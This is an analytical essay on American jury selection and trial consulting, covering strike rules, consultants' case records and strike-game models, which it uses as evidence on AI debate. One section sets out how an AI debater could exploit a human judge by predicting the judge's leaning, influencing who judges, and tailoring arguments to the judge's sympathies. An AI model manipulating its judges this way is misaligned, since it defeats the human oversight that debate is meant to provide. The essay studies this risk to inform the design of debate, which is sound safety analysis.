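# Jury Selection and Jury Consulting as Evidence on How Far an AI Debater Could Target Its Judges

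## How juries are chosen, and how the question arises for AI debate

Jury selection is how an American court chooses the citizens who will decide a trial. The court summons people at random, the trial judge and sometimes the lawyers question them, and the judge dismisses those who cannot be impartial. Each side may then remove a limited number of those who remain without giving a reason. Lawyers have long used these removals to try to get a jury that favours their client, and since the early 1970s some have paid social scientists to help them. Trials therefore provide the longest record of opponents trying to choose the people who will judge them.

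That record bears on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides which side won. A system that could predict how a particular judge would decide, or influence the choice of judge, might win debates it ought to lose. That advantage is hard to measure directly, but lawyers have tried something similar for decades, and researchers have studied how well it works.

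### From summons to seated jury

According to *Juror Selection Process*, a guide from U.S. Courts, each federal court draws names at random from state voter lists, and adds other sources, such as lists of licensed drivers, where voters alone would not represent the community. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) explains that Florida draws names from driving licence and state identity card records, and accepts only adult citizens who live in the county and have no felony conviction. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023), a review of research on the jury system, puts the national no-show rate among people called for jury service at 8%.

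Court staff send a random group of the people who do appear, called the venire, to the courtroom for each trial. *Jury Selection Procedures in United States District Courts* (Bermant, 1982) reports that six federal trial judges typically asked for 30 to 35 people when a single defendant faced a felony charge. They asked for more when the case had attracted publicity or was likely to stir strong feelings.

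Questioning, called voir dire, comes next. In federal court, often only the trial judge asks questions, though the lawyers suggest some in advance. Bermant and Shapard (1978), in *The Voir Dire Examination, Juror Challenges, and Adversary Advocacy*, reported a survey of 420 federal trial judges. About 70% did all the questioning themselves in civil trials, and about 75% did so in criminal trials. Voir dire usually took less than half an hour. In most states, the trial judge decides whether lawyers may take part. In what Diamond and Hans call a limited voir dire, the judge asks the whole group a few yes-or-no questions and relies on people to raise a hand if they think they might be biased. An expansive one may begin with a written questionnaire, followed by open-ended questions from the lawyers, sometimes to one person at a time in private. For the most prominent trials, U.S. Courts note,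 hundreds or even thousands of people may fill in a long questionnaire before being questioned in person.

This choice matters a great deal because lawyers can act only on what the answers reveal. Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., began privately interviewing people who had stayed silent during group questioning, one of whom was a defendant's fiancée. In 27 of 30 criminal trials, he found at least one person he had to remove.

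A lawyer who thinks a prospective juror cannot be impartial can challenge that person for cause. Typical grounds are a stake in the outcome, a family tie to someone in the trial, or a fixed view of one of the parties. The trial judge rules on each challenge and may also dismiss people without one, and the law does not limit how many people can be dismissed for cause. The trial judge considers everyone who remains fit to serve. In most versions of the procedure, the lawyers use their peremptory strikes, which need no stated reason, only after this stage.

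Kostyshak and Sukhatme counted how many people were removed at each stage of jury selection in one large Florida county between 2015 and 2017. Trial judges removed about 36% of the venire for cause, nearly always on their own initiative. Prosecutors removed 9.6% with peremptory strikes, and defence lawyers removed 11.8%. Another 22.9% were neither struck nor needed, and 20% served on a jury. The two sides' peremptory strikes together removed about as many people as served.

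Their worked example is set in Florida, which uses six jurors in all but capital cases and gives each side six strikes in an ordinary felony case. Members of the venire are numbered at random, and the lawyers consider them in order, with the prosecution deciding first on each. In the example, the defence uses all six strikes, the prosecution uses four, and nine people have already been removed for cause. The six seats go to numbers 3, 6, 10, 12, 21 and 25. They are seated because they are the first six left after these removals, not because either side chose them. The defence might want to strike number 25 too, but it has no strikes left.

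### What lawyers know when they strike

Courts differ in how many potential jurors lawyers can question before striking any, which affects how far a side can shape the jury. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) distinguishes two types of procedure. Under strike-and-replace, the lawyers question a small group, sometimes a single person, and must decide whom to strike before they know who comes next. The next person in line replaces anyone they strike. Under the struck-jury method, the lawyers question everyone who could serve before either side strikes anyone.

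A federal felony trial needs twelve jurors and allows sixteen strikes in all, so under the struck-jury method the court first clears 28 people through challenges for cause. Twelve remain when both sides have finished striking. According to Bermant and Shapard, the method's main attraction for a lawyer is that striking a doubtful juror can't bring in a worse one, as it can under strike-and-replace.

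Actual courts mix the two methods. John Feikens, one of the trial judges in Bermant's report, seated twelve people and replaced them as needed when a trial was likely to last less than three weeks, because lawyers in such cases rarely used all their strikes. For longer or more complicated trials, Feikens called 28 people. In Florida, the next person in line takes an empty seat, as in strike-and-replace, but both sides have already heard that person answer questions, so for the lawyers' purposes the method is much closer to a struck jury. Courts can also set rules for the order of strikes. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Jury Selection Procedure*, the two sides strike in six rounds, and a side that passes in any round loses that strike for good.

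### Limits on strikes

The number of strikes ("challenges" in older legal language) normally rises with the seriousness of the charge. Florida law gives both sides the same number (Florida Senate, *Number of peremptory challenges*, 2020). The federal rule gives the defence more strikes than the prosecution in ordinary felony cases (Justia, *Rule 24*).

| Charge | Prosecution strikes | Defence strikes |
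|---|---|---|
| Florida: up to 12 months in prison | 3 | 3 |
| Florida: more than 12 months, short of life | 6 | 6 |
| Florida: life imprisonment or death | 10 | 10 |
| Federal: misdemeanour | 3 | 3 |
| Federal: felony | 6 | 10 |
| Federal: death penalty sought | 20 | 20 |

The Supreme Court has also ruled out certain grounds for a strike. When James Batson was tried in Kentucky for burglary and receiving stolen goods, the prosecutor struck all four African Americans in the jury pool, and the jury convicted him. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), according to U.S. Courts, the Supreme Court held that striking jurors because of their race violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994) extended the rule to sex. Alabama, suing a man for child support, had used nine of its ten strikes on men, and the jury was all women. The state argued that men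 might sympathise more with the alleged father and women with the mother. The majority replied that Alabama had offered almost no support for the idea that sex alone predicts a juror's attitudes.

A lawyer who suspects a forbidden motive for a strike can object. The other side must then give a neutral reason, and the trial judge decides on the spot whether to believe it. Lawyers can easily come up with plausible reasons, so the ban is notoriously hard to enforce, as Moro and Van der Linden put it. Some critics would rather abolish peremptory strikes, as Arizona did in 2021.

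Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result in *J.E.B.* but regretted some of its consequences. She wrote that experienced lawyers will often correctly sense which jurors are least sympathetic without being able to explain how, and that this is precisely why the peremptory strike is valuable. This is a factual claim about lawyers' ability to read people, and Bermant and Shapard had already dismissed a stronger version of it, made by a former president of the country's trial lawyers' association, as "preposterous".

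The same former president said openly that lawyers want voir dire to produce a jury that favours their clients, whereas courts want an impartial one. The usual way to reconcile these aims is to argue that each side will remove the people most hostile to it, leaving a fair-minded middle. This works only if the two sides are about equally good at spotting hostile jurors, and Bermant and Shapard thought researchers had hardly begun to check whether they are.

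### What a trial consultant does

In scientific jury selection, the classic form of trial consulting, a consultant first surveys the community from which the venire will come. Interviewers ask residents about traits such as age, sex and job, and about attitudes that might matter in the case. They then read out a summary of the facts and ask for a verdict. The consultant analyzes the answers statistically to find which traits and attitudes go with a vote for each side, then drafts questions for the juror questionnaire or voir dire to identify them. The consultant rates each member of the venire on the answers and advises the lawyer whom to strike first. Many consultants also run mock trials, where mock jurors hear a shortened version of the case. These reach fewer people than a survey but more closely resemble a real trial. The method first drew wide attention in 1972, at the trial of the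 Harrisburg Seven, a group of antiwar activists. Consultants now work mainly on civil suits with a lot of money at stake, and much of what they sell is help with witnesses and presentation. Their selection advice is worth paying for only if the traits in the survey predict votes at trial and the consultant predicts those votes better than the lawyer would have alone.

### The same question in AI debate

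Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems, the debaters, take opposite sides of a question and respond to each other's points. A human, the debate judge, reads the exchange and decides who won, and developers can use the verdict to reward the winner in training. Debate is meant for questions too long or too technical for the debate judge to answer unaided. Its advocates hope that exposing a flaw in a false argument will be easier than hiding one, so that honest argument tends to win. Courts defend partisan strikes in a similar way, arguing that each side's self-interest keeps the other's in check.

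Where a question has a known answer, researchers can test that hope by counting how often the debate judge picks the right side. They cannot do this for questions of value, such as whether a hospital should give a scarce treatment to the youngest patients or to the sickest, because there is no answer key. One debate judge might weigh the arguments carefully, another might side with a debater that guessed their sympathies and played on them, and both could reach the same verdict. Researchers could not use accuracy to detect that the second judge had been misled. Jury researchers have long faced the same difficulty, because they seldom know whether a defendant was guilty. They instead ask how often different jurors, or different strikes, would have changed the verdict, and one can ask the same about a debate over values.

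A debater trying to exploit its debate judge could use prediction, selection and tailoring. Prediction means inferring the judge's leaning from background, stated opinions or earlier decisions. Selection means influencing who judges, either by objecting to some candidates or by swaying whoever assigns debate judges to debates. Tailoring means choosing the arguments, examples and tone most likely to work on that judge. Prediction helps the debater only through selection or tailoring, and the people who run the debate can prevent selection by giving debaters no say in who judges.

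Jury selection bears directly on prediction and selection, since lawyers estimate jurors' leanings and use the estimates to decide whom to strike. It bears on tailoring only indirectly, because a trial lawyer addresses six or twelve jurors at once, in open court, and cannot make a separate case to each of them, whereas a debater may have a single debate judge to convince. Lawyers do some tailoring. They start persuading during voir dire, and Bermant and Shapard cite a study in which more than 40% of what lawyers told prospective jurors served to instruct them rather than to learn about them. Consultants also try out arguments on mock jurors. But records of who was struck and how the jury voted cannot show how many votes a better-fitted argument would have moved. They can help to show how accurately anyone can read a stranger's leaning from a questionnaire and a few minutes of answers, which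 a debater would also have to do before tailoring an argument.

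## Case reports: trials credited to jury consultants

The first evidence that social scientists could help one side choose its jurors came from trials that side won. Most of the accounts were written by consultants and journalists. They describe the methods in useful detail but are much weaker evidence that the methods changed the verdict.

### The Harrisburg Seven

In early 1972, federal prosecutors in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, tried seven antiwar activists on charges of conspiring to kidnap Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and to blow up heating tunnels in Washington. Six of the defendants, who became known as the Harrisburg Seven, were Catholics, including priests and nuns, and the seventh was Eqbal Ahmad, a Pakistani journalist. Jay Schulman, a sociologist at Columbia University, suspected that the government had chosen Harrisburg for its conservatism. He and several colleagues,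 including the social psychologist Richard Christie, volunteered to help the defence.

Christie described their survey in a 1974 radio interview, MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection*. The team took names at regular intervals from the list of registered voters, asked 840 people simple questions by telephone, and interviewed 240 at length in person. About 40 volunteers took part, and the operation cost the defence roughly $400. In *Scientific Jury Selection*, a review of the field, Cleary puts the sample at more than 1,000, perhaps by adding the two groups together, and reports that eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defence.

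According to Life of the Law's radio documentary *Bit of an Edge* (2015), the survey found that young people were more hostile to the government, women felt more empathy for defendants, and residents without a college education leaned more liberal. A lawyer's rule of thumb would probably miss the last of these, which was a local pattern. In court, the defence lawyers asked prospective jurors about their age, marriage, religion and feelings about the war, while the sociologists rated each person from 1 (keep) to 5 (strike). Schulman said in the MPR interview that the survey identified a social type but the person in the courtroom was an individual, so his teams also watched how people answered.

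Selection took about a month. The defence got five jurors it considered ideal, all of them young, mostly apolitical white women. UPI's *Berrigan Jury In Recess* (1972) reported that the full jury had nine women and three men. After 64 prosecution witnesses, the defence called none. The jurors could not agree on the conspiracy charges, and accounts of the trial usually put their final vote at ten to two for acquittal. They convicted only on minor counts of smuggling letters out of prison, and an appeals court later overturned most of those convictions.

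Valerie Hans, a jury scholar interviewed by Life of the Law, counts the failure to convict in such a conservative place as a success for the method. That follows only if people who disliked the defendants in a survey would have voted to convict them after hearing the evidence, and the evidence was poor. The star witness was an FBI informer who had been in prison for forging cheques, and the consultants likened such informers to three-dollar bills. According to Time, the defence argued that the letters behind the conspiracy charge were loose talk. An ordinary Harrisburg jury might have doubted the evidence too, so it is unclear whether it would have convicted.

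### Two trials with fuller records

Two years later, a federal jury in New York acquitted John Mitchell, Richard Nixon's former attorney general, and his co-defendant Maurice Stans. Prosecutors had accused them of conspiring to obstruct an investigation of the financier Robert Vesco in return for $200,000 in cash for Nixon's re-election campaign. Zeisel and Diamond (1976), in *The Jury Selection in the Mitchell-Stans Conspiracy Trial*, examined how the lawyers chose the jury.

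The defence had an opinion survey, but it also had twice the usual number of strikes. Because of the hostile publicity, the trial judge allowed each defendant ten, and the defence agreed to let the prosecution have two extra. With 20 strikes to the prosecution's 8, the defence lawyers had far more room to act on both the survey and their own hunches. Zeisel and Diamond asked for a copy of the survey, which the defence promised but never sent.

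Zeisel and Diamond's study follows one juror, Choa, from voir dire through deliberations. An acquaintance placed his politics "to the right of Ivan the Terrible". Mitchell's lawyer, Peter Fleming, told Zeisel and Diamond that the defence had not inquired about Choa's views. Fleming wanted him because of one remark during voir dire, when Choa described the case as a contest between powerful people in the administration and powerful people who had left it. If Choa helped the defence, the credit for seating him belongs to Fleming, who listened closely to that answer, and not to the survey.

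Fukurai, Butler and Krooth (1994) give a more complete description of a consultant's method in *Sociologists in Action*. In 1987 they advised the defence in the McMartin trial in Los Angeles. Prosecutors had charged Raymond Buckey and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey, with molesting children at the family's preschool. The consultants mailed questionnaires to 1,000 people on the county's list of qualified jurors, received 407 replies, and looked for traits and attitudes associated with believing the defendants guilty. Respondents were more likely to believe this if they did not think children could be trained to testify about things that never happened, or if a relative or close friend had suffered abuse. Older people, women, Hispanic respondents and those with less education were also more likely to believe the defendants guilty.

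The consultants applied these results to the 205 people in the venire, who had filled in their own questionnaire. Observers in the courtroom also rated them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as empathy towards the defendants and analytic ability. They gave the most weight to "gut reaction". The consultants then ranked everyone from 1, the least biased, to 205. The ranking sometimes overrode the impression a person made. Juror 94 told the trial judge that she could be fair, and she seemed fair to the observer. But she had written that Raymond Buckey was "definitely guilty" and her score was among the worst, so the defence struck her. Juror 48, who had one of the best scores, became foreperson.

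All twelve jurors and six alternates scored well, and all had written that they were unsure of the defendants' guilt. Fukurai and colleagues contrast this with a county where, they say, more than 90% of people had already decided on guilt. That figure leaves out everyone without an opinion, so it makes undecided jurors seem harder to find than they were. In Fukurai and colleagues' own survey, about 30% of those who answered thought Peggy McMartin Buckey guilty and 66% did not know. Of the 205 people in the venire, six thought one or both defendants definitely guilty.

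In January 1990, after nine weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted on 52 counts and deadlocked on 13. Fukurai and colleagues conclude that their method was effective. But their scale measured how closely a person resembled people who had presumed guilt before the trial. They do not report whether it predicted how anyone voted after hearing the evidence, and they could hardly have tested this on a jury whose members all had good scores. The prosecution also had consultants, and its case was weak. The district attorney had already dropped the charges against five other defendants for lack of evidence. When prosecutors retried Raymond Buckey on some of the remaining counts, the second jury deadlocked as well.

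### Why a list of wins proves little

In 1975 a jury took 78 minutes to acquit Joan Little, a Black prisoner in North Carolina accused of murdering her white jailer. Bermant and Shapard recount that her lawyer said he had "bought" the verdict with a large defence fund. Her consultants, McConahay, Mullin and Frederick, believed they had made a difference but admitted in *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones* (1977) that they could not be certain. They thought that moving the trial to another county had probably mattered more than choosing the jury. The trial judge had called the case against Little one of the weakest he had seen in more than twenty years.

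Even their survey's contribution is hard to isolate. The defence combined a statistical model, which cost about $35,000 to build, with ratings of personality and body language, the lawyers' judgment, Little's feelings and the advice of a psychic. These sources agreed about 90% of the time. McConahay and colleagues also suggested that hiring experts might work as a placebo, giving the lawyers confidence and making them prepare and argue better.

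They nevertheless thought the overall record impressive. They knew of fifteen trials in which the defence had used these techniques, and all fifteen had ended in acquittals or hung juries. They wrote that the odds of this happening by chance were less than 4 in 100,000. That is the probability of fifteen heads in a row, so the calculation assumes that each defendant had an even chance of conviction. If weak evidence and good lawyers had given each defendant an 80% chance of avoiding conviction, the probability of all fifteen doing so would be 3.5%. At 90%, it would be about one in five.

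Such favourable odds are plausible because clients who hire consultants differ from those who don't. Cleary points out that someone who can afford a consultant can usually afford a better lawyer, and that a lawyer who hires one is likely to be thorough in other ways. Defendants in the political trials of the 1970s also attracted money and volunteers, and several faced prosecutions that relied on paid informers.

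Consultants also decide which results the public hears about. Bob Bettler, who works for a large consulting firm, told Life of the Law that his clients had won about 13 of the 15 trials for which he had good data, but he has not published the figures. A consultant with no skill whose clients would win 80% of their trials anyway will average 12 wins in 15, and will win 13 or more about 40% of the time. If 700 equally unskilled consultants each took 15 trials with even odds, two or three of them would probably win at least 13 by luck, and they would be the ones with a record worth advertising. A skilled consultant who takes difficult cases and raises each client's chances from 30% to 40% will average only six wins in 15.

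Losses are just as hard to interpret. Lat (2024), in *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, notes that Donald Trump hired consultants for two recent trials and lost both, but one of Lat's sources blames an unfavourable jury pool for one of the losses. In large civil suits both sides usually have a consultant, so almost any verdict gives one of them a win. An AI debater's win rate is also poor evidence of how well it targets its judges, because it can win often by arguing the stronger side without assessing the judges at all.

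None of these reports includes the verdict that a different jury would have reached in the same trial. To address this, McConahay and colleagues proposed an experiment that would randomly assign 45 trials to three equal groups. In the first group, consultants would choose the jurors. In the second, they would simply endorse the lawyers' choices, and the third would have no consultants. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of good advice from that of a boost to morale. The researchers expected the experiment to be very expensive and thought some people would object to it on ethical grounds.

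### The critics and the consultants' reply

Outsiders have few other ways to judge consultants, who need no licence and no particular degree. Consultants also don't have to disclose that they are working on a case, according to Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection*. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), which compares human and algorithmic selection, notes that few studies have rigorously tested whether consultants' predictions beat chance. Bermant and Shapard gave the reason in 1978, writing that people who earn their living from trials gain nothing by exposing their own mistakes. They wanted disinterested evaluators to work alongside the trial teams.

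The data usually belong to the client, who has no reason to release them. Heise and Heise (2026) argue in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science* that research done privately for a client raises fewer concerns about integrity than other empirical social science, but still deserves scrutiny because it aims to influence trials. They would leave the remedy largely to contracts between consultants and clients, with law schools training lawyers to be better buyers of consulting services. A client could then insist, for example, on written predictions before the verdict. This would help that client, but others would learn how accurate consultants are only if someone published the results.

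Many consultants reply that critics have mistaken their aim. In *Weird Science*, Broda-Bahm (2012), a former president of the American Society of Trial Consultants, writes that lawyers can only "unpick" a jury. On this view, the consultant estimates, mainly from the attitudes people express, who poses the greatest risk of bias, and does not try to forecast the verdict. Leibold (2015), in *Who Is the Ideal Juror to Look for During Voir Dire?*, likewise calls the work "de-selection".

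This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a consultant to rank the whole venire correctly, since a side with six strikes needs to find only the six worst people. But the consultant still has to predict who they are, and striking them achieves nothing if they would have voted like everyone else. Broda-Bahm's conclusion that there is no opportunity to stack a jury doesn't follow either. Little's defence persuaded the trial judge to dismiss so many people for cause that it still had 13 of its 14 strikes when the twelfth juror was being chosen. It also knew roughly how many favourable people were in the pool from a questionnaire sent out with the summons. It could therefore turn down promising candidates and wait for better ones, and the final jury included two health-food waitresses.

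Consultants also say that selection is now the smaller part of their work. Lat describes mock trials lasting two to four days, with perhaps 50 to 100 mock jurors who respond on tablets as they listen and then deliberate in groups. In one antitrust case, a consultant saw that rehearsal was making the defendant stiff and told his lawyers to let him testify without it. The jury acquitted him in under two hours. His lawyer credits the consultant for that advice, which was unrelated to jury selection.

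### The growth of the trade

Schulman's group began as volunteers for a cause, and some of the researchers founded the National Jury Project in 1975 to help other political defendants. Richer clients soon began hiring jury consultants. In 1980 the telephone company MCI used scientific jury selection in its antitrust suit against AT&T, and the jury awarded it $600 million. Two years later, 24 consultants met in Phoenix to found what became the American Society of Trial Consultants. By 1999 the field had more than 400 firms and 700 practitioners, with $400 million in business, according to an estimate by Franklin Strier that Cleary cites. Life of the Law gave the same $400 million as the annual figure in 2015, so it may have repeated the older estimate.

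Prices are better documented. In 2015, Life of the Law reported fees of $250 to $450 an hour, and totals of $10,000 to $500,000 for a civil case. For 2024, Lat gives a range from tens of thousands of dollars for a few days' work to millions for a consultant who joins early and stays through a long trial. Orin Snyder, a prominent trial lawyer, told Lat that he had not gone to trial without a consultant in 15 years. Alex Spiro, another prominent trial lawyer, prefers to trust his own instincts.

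Clients' willingness to pay is some evidence that they get something of value, but it does not show that jury selection works, because they are also buying mock trials and help with witnesses. It also does not imply a large effect, since in a $100 million suit, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $1 million on average. No client could detect such a small improvement from the few trials it is likely to fight.

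## Theory: what limited strikes can achieve

Wins and losses don't show how much a strike helps, so several researchers have calculated how much it could help a lawyer who reads jurors well. Most of their models assume that lawyers know each juror's leaning exactly, so the results are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Even so, the gains are often small, because the other side has strikes too.

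### The standard model

Brams and Davis (1978), in *Optimal Jury Selection*, treated jury selection as a game between prosecution and defence. The two sides question prospective jurors one at a time and learn each person's probability of voting to convict. Neither side knows who comes next, but both know how these probabilities are distributed in the population. Brams and Davis assumed that jurors vote independently and that conviction requires a unanimous vote, so the chance of conviction is the product of the seated jurors' probabilities. The prosecution tries to maximise this chance and the defence tries to minimise it.

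A side should strike a prospective juror only if it expects to do better by using the strike than by seating that person. That expectation depends on how many seats remain and how many strikes each side has left, so Brams and Davis solved the game backwards from the last decision. At each stage, there are two cut-offs for a juror's probability of voting to convict. The defence strikes anyone above the upper cut-off, the prosecution strikes anyone below the lower one, and anyone in between is seated.

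Roth, Kadane and DeGroot had built a very similar model in *Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries* (1976). At the time, survey-based selection was used mainly by defendants, and some people feared what prosecutors could do with it using the government's money. Their simplest example has one seat to fill and one strike for each side, with candidates' probabilities of convicting spread evenly between 0 and 1.

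The game can be solved by working backwards from its end. If neither side has a strike left, the next person sits, and the chance of conviction averages 1/2. If only the defence has a strike left, it strikes anyone above 1/2. Half the time the next candidate is below 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and the defence accepts. Otherwise it strikes and gets a random replacement, who averages 1/2. The overall average is therefore 3/8. By the same reasoning, it is 5/8 if only the prosecution has a strike left.

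If the prosecution strikes the first candidate, only the defence has a strike left, so the prosecution can expect 3/8. It should therefore strike the first candidate only if that person is below 3/8. By the same reasoning, the defence should strike only someone above 5/8. The defence should accept a candidate at 0.6, even though that person is worse for it than average, because striking would leave the prosecution with the only remaining strike.

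With one strike each, the expected chance of conviction before the first candidate appears is exactly 1/2, the same as with no strikes. A strike that the other side cannot answer shifts the expected chance of conviction by 1/8. One strike each still lowers the chance of seating someone whose probability of convicting is below 0.1, from 10% to 7.5%. Under the struck-jury method, the two sides would see three candidates and leave the middle one, which would lower that chance to 2.8%.

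Who decides first makes no difference when the two sides agree about every candidate, but it matters when their opinions are unrelated, because they will sometimes both dislike the same person. Whoever decides first can then accept that person and leave the other side to use its strike. In the one-seat game, Roth and colleagues found that going first on the first candidate is worth 1/32 to either side.

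### Unequal and equal strikes

Unequal strikes move the average. Bermant and Shapard simulated federal felony trials, in which the defence has ten strikes and the prosecution six. They gave each member of the venire a score from −8 (most favourable to the defence) to +8 (most favourable to the prosecution), with every score equally likely. Under the struck-jury method, with both sides reading the scores perfectly, the average seated juror scored −1.17. The four extra strikes therefore moved the average towards the defence by only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the venire's scores. With equal strikes, the average would not shift. *Fair Numbers of Peremptory Challenges in Jury Trials* (Kadane and Kairys, 1979) proposes a statistical model for working out how many strikes each side should have.

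The strikes had a much larger effect on the spread of opinion within a jury. The gap between the most pro-defence and most pro-prosecution juror averaged 6.4 points, compared with 14.3 when neither side struck anyone.

In *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, Ford (2010) studied what happens when both sides have the same number of strikes and use them well. In one model, lawyers know how often each person would vote to convict across criminal trials in general. Most people's rates are in the middle of the range, and the average is 55.6%. In the other model, lawyers know how each person will vote in the case at hand, so the venire divides into people who will convict and people who will acquit. The table gives results for juries of twelve when the court considers people in a fixed order.

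| Strikes per side | Average chance of voting to convict | Standard deviation among jurors (percentage points) | Majority-camp jurors, 55% of population | Majority-camp jurors, 65% of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 55.9% | 7.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 55.9% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| 24 | 56.0% | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.6 |

When lawyers know only general tendencies, equal strikes raise the jury's average likelihood of convicting only slightly but make the jurors much more alike. The average rises because strikes pull the jury towards the population's median, which here is slightly above the mean. In a more lopsided population, the median and mean are further apart, so the rise is larger. Ford found that where the average person would convict 83% of the time, 24 strikes per side raised that average by 3.5 percentage points.

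When potential jurors fall into two camps, strikes greatly favor the larger one. Suppose each side has 12 strikes, so 36 people are in contention for a 12-person jury. If they split 20 to 16, each side removes 12 opponents and the jury splits 8 to 4. If they split 27 to 9, the larger camp's side removes all nine opponents, and the jury is unanimous before the trial starts. The side with less community support has as many strikes, but it runs out while opponents remain.

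Ford thinks this almost certainly favours conviction in practice, since American juries convict in most trials. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Ford had no data on how leanings are distributed and chose the curve in the first model for convenience. The two-camp model assumes that lawyers predict every vote correctly, so its results are an upper limit.

Ford also concludes that strikes make verdicts less predictable, because one jury may lean heavily to one side and the next heavily to the other. Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest instead that giving both sides more strikes could make outcomes more alike for similar defendants. Which effect occurs depends on how leanings are distributed in the population. If they follow a bell curve, six accurate strikes per side reduce the standard deviation of a twelve-person jury's average leaning from about 0.29 to 0.22 times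 the standard deviation among individuals. If the population consists of two equal camps, strikes increase the jury share of whichever camp happens to have more people in the venire. Ford found that with 36 strikes per side, 44% of juries had at least ten members from one camp.

### Extreme jurors and minorities

Moro and Van der Linden added a majority group and a minority group to the standard model. Lawyers in the model expect minority jurors to lean towards acquittal. They compared the struck-jury method with strike-and-replace by simulating 50,000 juries of twelve for each setting, with six strikes per side.

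The struck-jury method was far better at keeping out extreme jurors. Fewer than 1% of its juries included anyone from the tenth of the population least likely to convict. Under strike-and-replace, 27% to 29% did, and with random selection more than 70% would have. A lawyer who sees people one at a time may use a strike on someone moderately bad and have none left when someone much worse appears.

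That same mistake gives members of a minority a better chance of serving. Suppose there is one seat to fill, each side has one strike, and a minority of 10% are all more likely to acquit than anyone in the majority. Under the struck-jury method, the prosecution always strikes a lone minority member among the three candidates, so a minority member can serve only if at least two of the three are from the minority, which happens about 3% of the time. Under strike-and-replace, the chance rises to 6.6% because the prosecution may already have used its strike. Random selection would give 10%.

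The cost to minorities depends on how different lawyers think the groups are:

| Juries with at least one member of a 10% minority | Random selection | Strike-and-replace | Struck jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups far apart | 72% | 17% | 2% |
| Groups slightly apart | 72% | 67% | 64% |

These are differences in what lawyers believe about the two groups, which may not match how the groups would vote. If lawyers wrongly think a minority favours acquittal, prosecutors will still remove its members but gain nothing. Strikes can therefore make a jury much less representative without making it more favourable to either side. Increasing the number of strikes left fewer extreme jurors and fewer minority jurors under either method.

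Removing extreme jurors also does not guarantee a balanced jury. Moro and Van der Linden, extending a 2015 result of Flanagan's, showed that the struck-jury method makes it more likely that most jurors come from the same side of the population's median. By their formula, when each party has six strikes, at least ten of twelve jurors fall on one side of the median about 15% of the time, compared with 4% under random selection. But many of those jurors will be close to the median, so such a jury may be lopsided without being extreme.

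A side with enough strikes can keep a minority off the jury entirely. Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, gives the example of a jury of ten chosen from 70 blue and 30 red people. If each side has 45 strikes, the side that prefers blue jurors can remove every red one. If each side instead picks five jurors, the side that prefers red can fill half the jury with red jurors, though they make up only 30% of the pool. Takatsuji proves that certain sequences mixing strikes and picks let each side guarantee its preferred group a proportional share of the seats.

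*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy, in which one side divides the population into as many groups as there are seats and the other chooses one person from each group. The paper proves that no workable procedure represents the population better when the two sides want opposite things and everyone knows what each side wants. Under either remedy, knowing more about the jurors would help a side much less than it would if that side could choose jurors freely.

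### A common scale for the gain

Real lawyers cannot read leanings exactly, so a useful estimate has to allow for error. Suppose that leanings in the venire, measured in standard deviations from the average, follow a bell curve. The correlation between a lawyer's predictions and the true leanings, r, is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. People predicted to be one standard deviation above average will be only r standard deviations above it, on average. At r = 0.3, 70% of the apparent advantage disappears.

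The lawyer strikes the fraction q of the venire with the worst predictions. Let z be the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction q of people below it, and let φ(z) be the height of the curve there. The predictions for those who remain average φ(z)/(1 − q). Multiplying by r gives the change in their true leanings, in standard deviations:

shift = r × φ(z) / (1 − q)

If a side has ten strikes among 28 candidates, q is 10/28, or 0.357, so z is −0.37 and φ(z) is 0.373. Dividing φ(z) by 1 − q, or 0.643, gives 0.58, so the shift is 0.58 × r standard deviations. At r = 0.3, the shift is 0.17 standard deviations.

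This assumes the other side does nothing. If it has the same predictions and uses six strikes of its own, the shift falls to 0.19 × r, or 0.06 at r = 0.3. If both sides also have the same number of strikes, they remove equal numbers of potential jurors from the two ends of the curve, and the average does not move.

| What the side can do | Shift in standard deviations | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.5 |
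|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike 6 of 24; opponent also strikes 6 with the same predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike 10 of 28; opponent strikes 6 with the same predictions | 0.19 × r | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Strike 10 of 28; opponent does nothing | 0.58 × r | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Choose the best 12 of 28 | 0.92 × r | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Choose the best 12 of 1,000 | 2.60 × r | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.30 |

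The last two rows show how much advantage courts deny lawyers by not letting them choose jurors freely. A side that could choose its twelve favourites from 1,000 people would gain more than four times as much as one with ten unanswered strikes, using predictions of the same quality. Strikes only let a side remove the worst candidates, so it must accept whoever remains. A side with free choice can pick the people it predicts will be most favourable, and a larger pool has more people at that extreme. The rules of selection can therefore matter more than the skill of the person predicting. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 in the ten-strike case adds only 0.12.

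If the two sides have equal strikes but unequal skill, the side that predicts jurors better keeps a small advantage. Suppose each has six strikes among 24 people and they rely on unrelated clues. Each side shifts the average in its favor by roughly half its r, so a side with an r of 0.4 facing one with an r of 0.2 gains about 0.1 standard deviations. A consultant can therefore help, but much of the benefit disappears once the other side hires an equally good one.

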